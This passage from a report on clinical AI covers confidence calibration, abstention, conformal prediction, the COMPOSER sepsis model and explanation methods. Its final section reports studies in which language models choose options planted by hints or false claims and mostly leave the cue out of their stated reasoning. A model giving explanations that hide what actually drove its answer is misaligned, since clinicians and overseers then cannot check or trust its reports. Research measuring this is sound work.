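In this formula, c is the original confidence, h measures how likely it is that the answer does not rest on the image, and σ converts the sum to a value between 0 and 1. The analyst fits a, b and d to the marked answers. To calculate h, software compares ten answers about the original image with ten about a slightly altered copy. None of this requires access to the model's internals. The estimator in *When Words Fall Short* (2026) also uses the model's hidden features, the numbers it computes internally, which commercial vendors generally do not release. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation*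 (2026) estimates something more practical, the risk that a response to a given query in a clinical system will be rejected. Rejections are easier to collect than expert verdicts, but a busy clinician can accept a wrong answer or reject a right one.

The last method changes the model itself. During training, the model answers a question and states a confidence p, and the developer applies the penalty (p − y)², where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model is right with probability q, the average penalty is

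q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The penalty is smallest when the stated confidence p equals q, the true chance of being right, so a model does best by stating its true chance. If the developer instead adds p for a right answer and subtracts p for a wrong one, the average reward is (2q − 1)p, and a model that is right 60% of the time does best by always stating 100%. A reward for correct answers alone gives the model no reason to state its confidence honestly, and a guess scores higher on average than "I don't know".

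### Taking the right answer away

Tahermazandarani and colleagues tested stated confidence on 500 questions from MedMCQA, a collection of Indian medical entrance exam questions. Five models each picked one of four options and gave a confidence. The researchers then repeated the test after replacing the correct option in every question with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer", which became the only correct choice.

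Their main measure is the unsafe confident error rate, the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly with a confidence at or above a threshold τ:

UCER = (number of wrong answers with confidence ≥ τ) / (number of questions)

The researchers set τ at 0.8. The table gives results for four of the five models. The study's figures for the fifth, LLaMA-3-8B, contradict one another in the second test.

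| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Unsafe confident errors | "Insufficient information" chosen after removal | Unsafe confident errors after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8% | 80.9% | 3.4% | 19.2% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 90.9% | 18.0% | 38.2% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.6% | 90.1% | 24.8% | 36.8% | 42.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 49.8% | 98.7% | 49.8% | 23.8% | 76.0% |

GPT-5 was by far the best calibrated on the original questions, but after the removal it abstained only half as often as GPT-4o. It picked a wrong option 81% of the time, compared with 62% for GPT-4o. But only about 23% of GPT-5's wrong answers had a confidence of 80% or more, compared with 69% of GPT-4o's. A hospital that hid every answer below 80% confidence would therefore have shown its doctors fewer than half as many wrong answers with GPT-5 as with GPT-4o.

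Even so, GPT-5's confidence fell far too little. When the right answers were removed, its accuracy dropped by 64 percentage points but its mean confidence dropped by only 12, from 81% to 69%. The unsafe confident error rate also misses errors made at lower confidence, so a model whose confidence never exceeded 79% would score zero. GPT-5's original mean of 81% was so close to the threshold that hiding every answer below 80% would probably have hidden many right answers too. Studies that report this rate should also report the share of right answers that reach the same threshold.

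The wording of the test may have made the models look worse than they are. Removing the right option leaves the clinical description unchanged, so a model that recognises the disease but cannot find it in the list still has enough information. Yet it is supposed to choose an option that says the information is insufficient. "None of the above" would have been a fairer choice.

The same study added warnings to the original questions, such as a note that the details might be incomplete. Confidence barely moved (GPT-4o's went from 90.9% to 89.5% under the strongest warning). The clinical details had not changed and accuracy held steady, so a calibrated model's confidence should have changed little. Tahermazandarani and colleagues' reading of the result as a failure to register uncertainty is therefore doubtful. The result does show that telling a model to be cautious does little to correct overconfidence,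 since GPT-4o remained about 9 points too confident.

### Medical image questions

Language models that also accept images have been less well calibrated than GPT-5 was on text. Byun and colleagues tested eight open models from three families on public sets of questions about radiology images, using agreement among 20 answers as the measure of confidence. The models were right 43% to 65% of the time, but their mean confidence was 64% to 95%. Every model was overconfident, by 19 to 34 percentage points. The largest Qwen3-VL model gave the same answer 95% of the time on average but was right 65% of the time, and the agreement method cannot detect this kind of consistent error.

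Larger models were not reliably better calibrated. Across 15 comparisons of a smaller model with a larger one from the same family, calibration improved in eight and got worse in seven. By contrast, *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the stated confidence of 15 commercial models on 200 non-medical questions, and the larger model in each generation had the better Brier score. The best two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.103, about level with a human volunteer at 0.105. Five models did worse than the 0.1875 that comes from guessing at random and stating 25% every time. But the Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration, so the two studies would be compatible if the larger models scored better mostly because they answered more questions correctly.

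Changing the prompt helped little in the image studies. Asking for step-by-step reasoning used 20 to 50 times as many tokens in Byun and colleagues' repeated-answer tests, with little or no benefit. Asking for several guesses, each with its own probability, helped somewhat. Du, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs*, threatened four models with punishment for confident errors. The average expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 44.3% to 42.5% for one model and rose for the other three.

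Du and colleagues had more success with cross-examination. They challenged the model's answer, then gave the question, the answer, the stated confidence and the model's rebuttal to a second, text-only model, which produced a new confidence. For LLaVA-Med, a model trained on biomedical images, the ECE fell from 44.3% to 26.2%, which is still large. The AUROC, here the chance that a right answer has a higher confidence than a wrong one, rose only from 0.49 to 0.55. Another of their models, MedVLM-R1, had been trained with reinforcement learning, which uses rewards, but its stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Training with rewards is therefore not enough unless the reward takes confidence into account.

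Recalibration improved the stated percentages far more than any prompt did. In Byun and colleagues' study, Platt scaling cut the average ECE of stated confidence from 0.24 to 0.04 on closed questions, such as yes-or-no questions, and from 0.42 to 0.04 on open ones, measured on questions not used for the fitting. These figures somewhat overstate the improvement, because the remaining error was about 0.10 when measured with groups of equal size, which suit confidences bunched near 100%.

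But Platt scaling doesn't change how answers are ranked by confidence, and that ranking was poor. For the three mid-sized models, the AUROC of stated confidence on closed questions was between 0.52 and 0.60. After recalibration, a model like that which is right 60% of the time gives nearly every answer a confidence close to 60%, which is calibrated but doesn't help a doctor decide which answers to check. The two-input estimator raised the AUROC by 5 percentage points on average, and by 10 for stated confidence on open questions, but its results on closed questions were inconsistent. 100 to 200 marked answers were enough to fit it.

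### What has improved in newer models

Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, repeated the answer-removal test on four models newer than GPT-4o (2024) and GPT-5 (2025): Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. On 100 questions from MedQA, a set based on the US medical licensing exam, they were right 92% to 96% of the time. When the right option was removed, they picked a wrong one 6% to 18% of the time. On 200 MedMCQA questions, they did so 25% to 41% of the time, compared with 81% for GPT-5 and 62% for GPT-4o in the earlier test.

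Part of that gap probably comes from differences between the tests. Afrasyab's replacement option read "None of the other answers is correct", which fits the situation better, and the prompt told the models that such an option might be the right choice. Wording can matter a lot. In *CLEAR* (2026), when the true diagnosis was missing from the options, GPT-5.2 abstained in more than 50% of cases if the option to abstain was labelled "NA", but in only 25% if it was labelled "IDK", for "I don't know". The newer models may well abstain better, but comparing the two studies can't show by how much. Afrasyab also collected no confidence figures for these questions, so the results don't measure the unsafe confident error rate.

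Evidence from outside medicine suggests that the best models have improved, but that models differ widely. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one, instead of declining or answering in part. The lowest rate that Artificial Analysis (2025) found in November 2025 was 26%. In its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), released in October 2026, the lowest was 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon, though the comparison is rough because the newer version uses harder questions. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but its net score (right answers minus wrong ones) was 46, which implies that it answered about 22% of all questions wrongly, or roughly 69% of those it failed to get right. The most accurate model is therefore not necessarily the best at avoiding wrong answers when it can't give a right one. Health is one of the benchmark's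 six subject areas, and the overall figures may not hold for it.

Health scores have risen too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a score of 64.7 on HealthBench Professional, a test built around how clinicians use language models, compared with 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51.8 for GPT-5.5. It also reports fewer factual errors in difficult conversations that users had flagged. All else equal, fewer errors mean fewer confident errors, but neither result shows whether answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked for calibration results in the technical reports of nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found none. A hospital that wants to use a model's stated confidence will probably have to measure its calibration on local cases.

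### From exam questions to notes and advice

Unlike an exam question, which has one right option and a few wrong ones, a visit note may contain dozens of statements, and the model has no set list of possibilities to consider. A note can also be accurate in every line and still omit an allergy. If 70% of automated scribes' notes contain errors, as in the evidence AHRQ cites, perfectly calibrated confidence that a note is error-free would average 30%, and the doctor still wouldn't know which line to check.

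A confidence for each statement in a note would be more useful than one for the whole note. Software splits the note into statements, such as "takes 5 mg of apixaban twice a day", and gets a confidence for each one, either by asking the model or by counting how many repeated versions of the note contain the same statement. Clinicians check a sample of statements against the recording or the patient's record, and an analyst uses the results to check and correct the confidences, as for any risk score. The doctor reviewing the note then sees the doubtful statements first.

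Combining confidence scores for individual claims into one score for the whole note is harder. If a note has 20 statements, each with a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is 36% (0.95²⁰), but only if the errors are independent. In practice, a wrong diagnosis tends to lead to a wrong treatment plan. Averaging the scores also gives a wrong dose the same weight as a wrong appointment time. Omissions get no score because there is no statement to score.

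Early results do not favour the claim-by-claim approach. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) tested one such method on general trivia. With the small model Llama-3.1-8B, the method's ECE was 0.200, compared with 0.046 for ordinary prompting with a few examples and 0.013 after Platt scaling. Its AUROC was 0.55, barely above the 0.53 from ordinary prompting. The paper leaves calibration for high-stakes fields to future work.

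Open-ended answers also need a judge to decide what counts as right. Afrasyab took 50 health conversations, deleted the second half of the user's last message and checked whether each model noticed the gap or gave a firm answer anyway. AI judges from the other three companies assessed each model's answers. They found unjustified firm answers in 8% of cases for Claude Opus 4.8, 21% for Grok 4.3, 30% for GPT-5.5 and 33% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. When GPT-5.5 judged its own answers, it found them unjustifiably firm in 14% of cases.

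Doctors were mostly stricter than the AI judges. On a sample of 50 responses, the four AI judges approved 66% to 84%, while two independent clinicians approved 52% and 70%. The stricter clinician rejected about one in four of the responses that all four AI judges approved. By Afrasyab's own count, the deletions left 14 of the 33 prompts behind that sample answerable, so some of the firm answers may have been reasonable. But the gap between the judges and the stricter clinician was no smaller on the prompts that really did lack clinical information.

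In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians declined to judge more often as the questions got harder, while among the AI raters this varied by model. A hospital that uses an AI judge to mark its calibration sample may therefore get firm verdicts on cases where a physician would have hesitated, and a confidence score fitted to those verdicts would carry the same error.

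Readers see a model's wording as well as any confidence score the system calculates. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense summarise experiments in which people adjusted their trust to how confident a model sounded. They tended to act on wrong answers in confident wording and to double-check right answers in hesitant wording. This position paper describes users in general, so it is indirect evidence about clinicians, who may know enough to spot some errors. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* lists "explaining uncertainty without overstating confidence" among its aims and describes physician-written criteria for grading responses. Graders can use those criteria to judge whether an answer sounds suitably cautious. A hospital would have to observe its doctors to find out whether a low score next to a confident sentence makes them check the answer.

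## Deciding when the system should give no answer

Once a system's confidence is calibrated, a hospital can use that confidence to decide which outputs clinicians see. The system can answer when its confidence is high and show a short set of possibilities when more than one remains plausible. It can also abstain, giving no answer and passing the case to a person. Many products always answer. A radiologist quoted in *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) complained that the software "will never say that it doesn't know".

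### What a referral costs

Abstention lowers the error rate among the remaining answers, but someone has to spend time reviewing each case the system leaves unanswered. In the invented example below, an AI image reader has assessed 1,000 scans, and a radiologist needs 10 minutes to review each one it declines to answer.

| Rule | Answered | Wrong answers | Error rate among answers | Referred | Review time |
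|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 1,000 | 87 | 8.7% | 0 | 0 |
| Answer at 80% confidence or more | 850 | 42 | 4.9% | 150 | 25 hours |
| Answer at 95% confidence or more | 600 | 12 | 2.0% | 400 | 67 hours |

The first 150 referrals remove 45 wrong answers, at a cost of 33 minutes of review for each. The next 250 remove only 30, at 83 minutes each. If the radiologist corrects just two errors in three, those prices rise to 50 and 125 minutes. In general, a referral is worth making when

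q × r × H > c

where q is the chance that the answer is wrong, r is the share of errors the reviewer corrects, H is the cost of an uncorrected error and c is the cost of a review. With a 10-minute review, an r of two thirds and an error priced at 120 minutes of staff time, the hospital should refer any case with more than a 12.5% chance of error. The middle group of scans, with a 12% error rate, falls just short. A missed brain bleed would cost far more than two hours, so the hospital would refer many more cases. The rule needs calibrated confidence, because q comes straight from it.

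The hospital has to choose its threshold from a sample of marked cases, and a low error rate in a sample may be luck. To account for this, *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) calculates an upper confidence limit on the error rate among answered cases at each candidate threshold. It then picks the threshold at which the system answers the most cases while that limit stays below the target.

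Suppose the target error rate is 5%, and at one threshold the system answers 200 sample cases and gets four wrong. The observed error rate is 2% and the exact 95% upper limit is about 4.5%, so the threshold passes. But a hospital that tries ten thresholds is more likely to see one pass by chance. The method therefore divides the permitted 5% chance of a false pass by ten, which raises the upper limit to about 6.2%, and the threshold fails. A hospital should check that its software makes this correction, because the paper's proof depends on it but its pseudo-code omits it. If no threshold passes, the method reports that the target is unattainable, and the hospital needs a better model, a better measure of confidence or a larger sample.

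### Prediction sets with a chosen coverage

Conformal prediction turns a model's scores into sets of possible answers that contain the correct answer at a chosen rate, called the coverage. The usual version, split conformal prediction, needs a calibration sample of patients with known diagnoses whose data the developers did not use to train the model. The following example uses 99 such patients, two possible diagnoses and a 90% coverage target.

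1. For each patient, the analyst subtracts the probability the model gave to the true diagnosis from 1. A patient whose true diagnosis had a probability of 80% gets a score of 0.20.
2. The analyst sorts the 99 scores and takes the one in position (99 + 1) × 0.9, the 90th smallest. Say it is 0.62.
3. For each new patient, the software keeps every diagnosis with a score of 0.62 or less, which means a probability of at least 0.38.

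When a patient's two possible diagnoses have probabilities of 70% and 30%, the system reports only the more likely one. When the probabilities are 55% and 45%, it reports both, and the hospital refers the patient to a doctor.

The 90% comes from counting the positions where a new score can fall. If the new patient is like the calibration patients, the score for that patient's true diagnosis is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions around the 99 sorted calibration scores. In 90 of those positions, it is no higher than the 90th score. This holds even for a poor model, which produces more sets containing both diagnoses. It depends on exchangeability, which *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes as the requirement that calibration and new cases come from the same distribution.

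The guarantee holds only on average over many possible calibration samples, and a single sample of 99 could easily give a coverage of 85% or 94%. Coverage is also different from accuracy among the patients who get a single diagnosis. A set with both diagnoses can't be wrong, so all the misses occur among the single diagnoses. If 40% of patients get both, a 10% miss rate overall means that about 17% of the single diagnoses are wrong (10/60). A hospital that mainly cares about the error rate among single diagnoses should control it directly, as Dong and Shinnou do.

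Like overall calibration, an overall coverage of 90% can hide a group with much lower coverage. If the sets contain the true diagnosis for only 52% of a group that makes up one patient in twenty, and for 92% of everyone else, the total is still 90% (0.95 × 92% + 0.05 × 52%). Calibrating that group separately fixes this, but a 90% target needs at least nine of its members, and a sample of 99 patients would include only about five. With fewer than nine, the software has to keep every diagnosis for everyone in the group, and the hospital refers them all.

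### COMPOSER and the "indeterminate" patient

A patient with probabilities of 55% and 45% is a close call, but a model can also give a high probability to a patient unlike any it has seen. COMPOSER, a sepsis model from the University of California San Diego, abstains in the second situation. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"*, explain how. Every hour, a neural network condenses the patient's vital signs, laboratory results and other data into a short list of numbers. Software compares this list with two reference sets, one taken from patients with sepsis and one from patients without it. For each set, it calculates

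p = (reference examples at least as unusual as the new patient) / (all reference examples)

If p is 0.05 or less for both sets, the software marks the patient "indeterminate" for that hour and gives no sepsis score. For example, suppose each set has 1,000 examples, and 30 in the first and 20 in the second are at least as unusual as the patient. The p-values are then 0.03 and 0.02, so the patient is indeterminate. If 80 examples in the first set were at least as unusual, its p-value would be 0.08 and the software would give a score.

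If new patients resembled the reference examples, this test should reject no more than about 5% of hours. It rejected 14% to 25% across the study's six groups of intensive care and emergency department patients, from San Diego and Emory University Hospital in Atlanta. One likely reason is that the developers selected the reference examples by how complete the data were and how well the model predicted them, rather than at random. They adjusted the cut-offs for this selection to get the best results, so the test is better seen as a tuned filter than as a statistical guarantee.

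In intensive care, the system marked 25% to 28% of hours without sepsis as indeterminate, about twice the rate for hours with sepsis (12% to 14%). In a typical group, only about 1% of patients with sepsis had all their septic hours marked as indeterminate.

In Emory's intensive care units, COMPOSER produced 0.043 false alarms per patient-hour, compared with 0.296 for an ordinary neural network. In a 20-bed unit, that is about one an hour instead of six. But the PPV was nearly the same, at 24.3% for COMPOSER and 23.0% for the ordinary network. If both figures count alerts in the same way, true alerts must have fallen almost as steeply as false ones. COMPOSER also handles old and missing measurements differently, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the reduction came from abstention.

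Shashikumar and colleagues concede that it is not obvious how staff should treat an indeterminate patient differently from one with a low score. They suggest separating indeterminate cases by cause, so that staff might order more blood tests for a patient with too little data. Without such guidance, a nurse who sees no alert may assume that the model found nothing wrong.

### Did COMPOSER save lives?

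COMPOSER went live in two San Diego emergency departments in December 2022. When a nurse opened the chart of a patient whose score was above the threshold, an alert showed the main factors behind the score. The nurse could reply that they suspected no infection, that treatment was already under way or that they would tell a doctor immediately. Nurses received about 235 alerts a month, fewer than two each, and chose to tell a doctor in about 55% of cases.

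Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, studied 6,217 patients with sepsis, 5,065 from the 705 days before the prediction model was launched and 1,152 from the 145 days after. After the launch, 9.5% died in hospital. A separate statistical model, fitted to the earlier months and adjusted for season, patient numbers, age and other illnesses, predicted 11.4% (95% interval 9.8% to 13.0%), so there were about 22 fewer deaths than predicted. After the launch, 53.4% of patients received the full set of recommended sepsis treatments, compared with a predicted 48.4%.

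The result depends heavily on the prediction. Mortality before the launch was 10.3%, so it actually fell by only 0.8 percentage points, or about nine deaths. A difference that small could easily be chance. The other 1.1 points come from the forecast that mortality would otherwise have risen, perhaps because the later period was mostly winter, when sepsis tends to be deadlier. The fall was also statistically significant at only one of the two sites, a hospital that serves many poor and uninsured patients.

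The number of patients with sepsis rose too, from 7.2 a day to 7.9. The study identified sepsis partly by blood cultures and antibiotics. If the alerts led doctors to order these for milder infections, more mild cases would have counted as sepsis, and the mortality rate would have fallen even if the alerts saved no lives. Typical severity at onset was the same in both periods, which counts against this explanation but does not rule it out. Winter could also explain the rise in cases.

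Even if COMPOSER did save lives, the study can't show that abstention contributed. The hospitals introduced the model, the alerts, staff training and regular feedback together. No patients were treated without these changes during the same period, and none were treated using the same model without the "indeterminate" label. A trial could isolate the effect of abstention by having the model also score the hours it would normally reject, and showing the resulting alerts for a randomly chosen half of patients.

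### Passing uncertain scores to a language model

In 2024 the San Diego group tested a version of COMPOSER that uses a language model for a second assessment before it alerts. In *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) used the language model for patients with COMPOSER scores between 0.5 and 0.75. The language model does not assess the indeterminate patients, who are a separate group.

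For each uncertain score, the language model searches the patient's notes for symptoms and signs such as fever or a suspected bacterial infection. A calculator then ranks severe sepsis against 18 conditions that resemble it. The system alerts if sepsis is among the top five and the language model has found a suspected bacterial infection. Scores above 0.75 trigger an alert regardless.

The researchers ran the system on 754 emergency visits without showing the alerts to staff. Sensitivity was 70.8%, the same as for COMPOSER alone, while the PPV rose from 25.1% to 58.2%. The division of labour seems to matter, because sensitivity was only 34.4% in an earlier test where they asked the language model directly whether patients with uncertain scores had sepsis.

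The PPV is probably too high, however. The researchers counted an alert as correct if sepsis ranked anywhere in the top five for a patient who had it, but as false only if sepsis ranked first for a patient who did not. If sepsis ranked third for a patient without it, the system could therefore raise an alert that was not counted as false. A hospital would need the figures recalculated with the same rule for both groups before it could estimate the workload.

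### When new patients differ from the calibration sample

Conformal prediction can fail badly when exchangeability does not hold. Eniolade (2026), in *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, trained five models to detect chronic kidney disease (CKD) using records of 400 patients from a hospital in Vellore, India. The coverage target was 90%. Coverage was between 80% and 98% on other patients from the same dataset, but between 21% and 25% on 97 patients from a hospital in Boston.

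The sets gave little warning of the failure. Four of the five models still assigned a single label to at least 80% of the Boston patients, and most of those labels were wrong. The logistic regression assigned a single label to every patient, and its coverage of 23.7% equalled the share of Boston patients who had kidney disease, so it had probably labelled all 97 as having it. The fifth model, XGBoost, produced an empty set for about half the patients because neither label reached its cut-off. This failure would have been easier to notice, because a hospital should treat an empty set as a reason to refer.

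This was a deliberately harsh test. Kidney disease affected 62.5% of the Indian patients, and the Boston records lacked seven of the models' 24 inputs, so Eniolade filled them with typical values from the Indian data. The models ranked the Boston patients about as well as chance, with AUROCs from 0.48 to 0.58. The Boston sample is a demonstration dataset for testing software and contains only 23 patients with kidney disease. The study shows that coverage can fall sharply while the output still looks decisive, but not how often this happens in real hospitals.

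A larger study from outside medicine suggests that the loss of coverage is hard to predict. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) examined eight supply-chain prediction tasks before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. Coverage fell by 0.1 percentage points in one task and by 77 in another, although all eight spanned the same period. The largest drops were mostly in models that relied heavily on a single input.

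Researchers have proposed several repairs, each with its own conditions.

| Repair | What it needs | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrate again on current local patients | Recent cases with known outcomes | Coverage can fall again if patients keep changing |
| Give more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new patients | Data on the new patients, but no outcomes | Assumes that patients with the same data have the same chance of disease in both places |
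| Give more weight to cases that seem relevant, such as recent ones | A judgement about relevance | Does not guarantee the target coverage |
| Adjust the cut-off as outcomes arrive | Quick and reliable outcomes | Sets may become too large to be useful |

In the second repair, if people over 80 make up 10% of the calibration sample but 30% of new patients, each person over 80 in the sample counts three times as much when the analyst chooses the cut-off. Lin and colleagues extend this idea to language models. They convert each prompt into numbers that represent its meaning, then estimate how typical it is of the new setting. When the new prompts are very different, ordinary weighting can put every possible answer in the set, so Lin and colleagues limit the weight that causes this. Their method gave more reliable coverage than the standard one on MMLU, a general multiple-choice test, but they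 did not test it on patient records.

In Lee's experiments, adjusting the cut-off restored coverage but made the prediction sets substantially less informative. None of these repairs would have made the kidney models useful. When a model ranks patients no better than chance, it can reach 90% coverage only by giving most of them both labels, and the hospital would then refer nearly everyone.

### Checking a closed image reader with other models

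A hospital often can't calibrate a commercial image reader because the product reports only "bleed" or "no bleed". *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) describes a workaround from Stanford University. The researchers trained five separate models to detect bleeding in the head on CT scans, ran them alongside a commercial product and counted how many agreed with it.

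The amount of disagreement needed to lower confidence depends on the product's answer. If the product reports a bleed, the monitor flags the scan for closer review when two or fewer of the five models agree with it. If the product reports no bleed, the monitor flags the scan only when none of the models agree. In either case, confidence increases when all five agree with the product.

On 2,919 scans, the product was wrong 20% of the time overall but only 9% of the time when all five other models agreed with it. All six were wrong together on 138 scans. Of these, 117 were missed bleeds if the study's breakdown refers to the product's answers, which is the only reading that makes its totals add up. About 12% of the scans that all six models labeled "no bleed" had one. Bleeds were unusually common in the test, at 45% of scans. If they occurred in 5%, the same error rates would leave a bleed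 in a little under 1% of unanimous negatives, and a radiologist who skimmed those scans would have no warning about them.

Fang and colleagues compared the gain in accuracy with the rate of false alarms, meaning flagged scans that the product had read correctly. When the product reported a bleed, the gain exceeded the false alarm rate at every prevalence they tested. When it reported no bleed, they judged the flags worthwhile only at a prevalence of 30%. At a prevalence of 5%, accuracy rose by 0.41% while 1.4% of scans were false alarms.

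That judgement treats an unnecessary review and a missed bleed as equally serious. By the same figures, radiologists would review three or four correctly read scans for each missed bleed they found, and many hospitals would accept that. The gains are a best case, though, because the researchers assumed that radiologists would correct every error the monitor flagged. Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026) add in their policy brief, *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, that performance differed by gender, age and race, and that each new use needs its own labelled training data.

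### How clinicians respond to displayed uncertainty

All these methods depend on clinicians making better decisions when they see a warning, but few experiments have tested whether they do. The scoping review *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (2025) found only two studies of what happens when clinicians see how certain the AI is. In one, the display improved their diagnoses overall, but they did worse when the AI reported high certainty, possibly because they relied on it too much. In the other, explanations of low-certainty recommendations helped experts but not non-experts.

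The first result suggests that a confidence display can do harm in cases where nobody expects trouble. If a perfectly calibrated system reports 95% confidence, a doctor who stops checking will miss the 5% of cases it gets wrong. The second result raises a concern for hospitals that send uncertain cases to whoever is on duty, since a junior doctor may gain little from the extra information.

Marking a case as unusual may be more useful than showing a percentage. Shashikumar and colleagues' 2021 paper cites an experiment in which a message identifying outliers helped people detect and correct a model's mistakes. A hospital can test its display by giving clinicians the same past cases with and without it. The test should include cases where the system was confident but wrong, because an average over mostly correct answers could hide the harm from those errors.

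## Making the system's reasoning open to checking

A low confidence score can prompt a clinician to recheck an output, but it doesn't identify what to check. A reviewer may want to know what in the patient's data influenced the output, whether the record or the medical literature supports each claim, and whether the system's explanation is faithful, meaning that it describes what actually produced the output.

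A well-supported explanation can still be unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't give the model's actual reason for its answer. Suppose a language model recommends a blood thinner for a patient with an irregular heartbeat, accurately citing the patient's stroke risk and a current guideline. But the model chose the drug because a note from another hospital named it, and it would have chosen a different drug if the note had named that one. A reviewer who checks only the guideline will not notice that the model relies on the note until a note is wrong.

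| Method | What it shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | How far each item of data raised or lowered a score | A large share can look like independent evidence of disease |
| Heat map | Which part of an image affected the output | It gives a location without saying what the model found there |
| Written reasoning | A readable argument for the answer | It can leave out what drove the answer |
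| Source-linked answer | Where to check each claim | The source may not support the claim or fit the patient |
| Separate steps with written rules | Which step and which rule produced the output | A rule can be perfectly clear and still be wrong or missing |

### Attributions and heat maps

A feature attribution divides the credit for a score among the inputs that produced it. SHAP, a common method, uses a rule from game theory: it adds the inputs to the calculation one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one changes the result. In an invented example, a sepsis model starts from an average risk of 10%. Adding only the patient's fever gives 20%, adding only an antibiotic prescription 22%, and adding both 40%.

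fever's share = ½(20 − 10) + ½(40 − 22) = 14 points

antibiotics' share = ½(22 − 10) + ½(40 − 20) = 16 points

The shares add up to the 30-point rise. As with the first Epic model, the points for antibiotics reflect a doctor's suspicion of infection and are not independent evidence of it. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) points out that attributions show which inputs mattered most but not what association the model learned from them. The shares also depend on what the software substitutes for an item it leaves out. It often uses average values, which can create impossible patients, such as a newborn with an adult's weight.

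A hospital can test whether its clinicians read such lists critically. For example, in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, the researchers shuffled the contributions among the features in 10 cases and showed doctors the result without telling them it was faulty.

Heat maps colour each region of a scan according to its estimated effect on the model's output. A bright patch over the base of a lung could mean that the model responded to signs of pneumonia, but it would look the same if the model had responded to a tube lying across that spot.

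### Does a language model report its real reasons?

A language model can explain its answer, but the explanation is also generated text and may not reflect how the model reached that answer. Researchers test this by adding a sentence to the prompt that points to a wrong answer. If the model gives that answer, they check whether its explanation mentions the added sentence.

Afolabi and colleagues added a hint such as "The correct answer is option B" to 100 of the MedQA exam questions. When the hint was wrong, ChatGPT-5 chose the hinted option 74% of the time, Claude 4.1 Opus 80% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 85%. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in about half of these runs, and the other two models' almost never did. A model trained to follow instructions may treat such a hint as an instruction, so the test is better evidence of whether models disclose a hint than of how they would treat a mistaken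 note. Changing the position of the right answer in the example questions had almost no effect.

In another test in the same study, each model listed up to five reasoning steps, each with a quotation from the question. The researchers then blanked out one quoted passage at a time in the question and asked it again. Only about 10% of the deletions changed the answer. This is weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than it seems, because a typical exam case contains several clues to the same diagnosis, and a doctor would also keep the diagnosis after losing one of them.

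Afolabi and colleagues also conclude that deleting steps helped more often than it hurt, and *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes help and harm as about equally common. Neither claim fits the study's results, in which accuracy fell by 1 to 5 percentage points after the deletions. The mistake comes from comparing rates in groups of very different sizes. ChatGPT-5 had 92 right answers that a deletion could spoil and only eight wrong ones that it could fix.

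Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, compared two kinds of cue on 8,627 questions: a fabricated clinical claim that supported a wrong option, and a bare assertion that the option was correct. They also separated a reasoning model's visible answer from its long working trace, which the makers of the leading commercial models withhold. The disclosure figures below come from a subset of 1,153 questions.

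| Model | Chose the planted option after a false claim | Chose it after a bare assertion | Visible answer mentioned the claim | Visible answer mentioned the assertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B (small, open) | 63% | 73% | 90% | 27% |
| gpt-oss-120b (large, open) | 43% | 62% | 46% | 7% |
| GPT-5.4 (commercial) | 21% | 49% | 48% | 13% |

All three models followed the bare assertion more often than the false claim and mentioned it less often. GPT-5.4 followed both cues less often than the open models did, but its visible answers were hardly more transparent about them than those of gpt-oss-120b. When GPT-5.4 didn't mention the assertion, it had chosen the planted option 61% of the time. OpenAI has since released stronger models, which may behave differently.

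When the cue was an assertion attributed to an authority, GPT-5.4 chose the planted option 71 percentage points more often, compared with 4 points when the assertion was attributed to the patient. In a hospital, the most likely authority is an earlier note. A wrong diagnosis that staff copy from one note to the next could therefore influence the model's answer, even though the answer cites only the patient's symptoms.

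Working traces mentioned the cue much more often, in 81% to 98% of cases. Even a trace that left it out could carry its influence, as Linzmayer and Elhadad showed with 40 such traces from the small DeepSeek model. They cut each trace at various points, pasted the opening part under the same question without the cue, and let the model finish. The planted answer still became more likely as the pasted part grew longer. Its probability reached 50% about a third of the way through the trace with false claims, and nearly three quarters of the way through with bare assertions.

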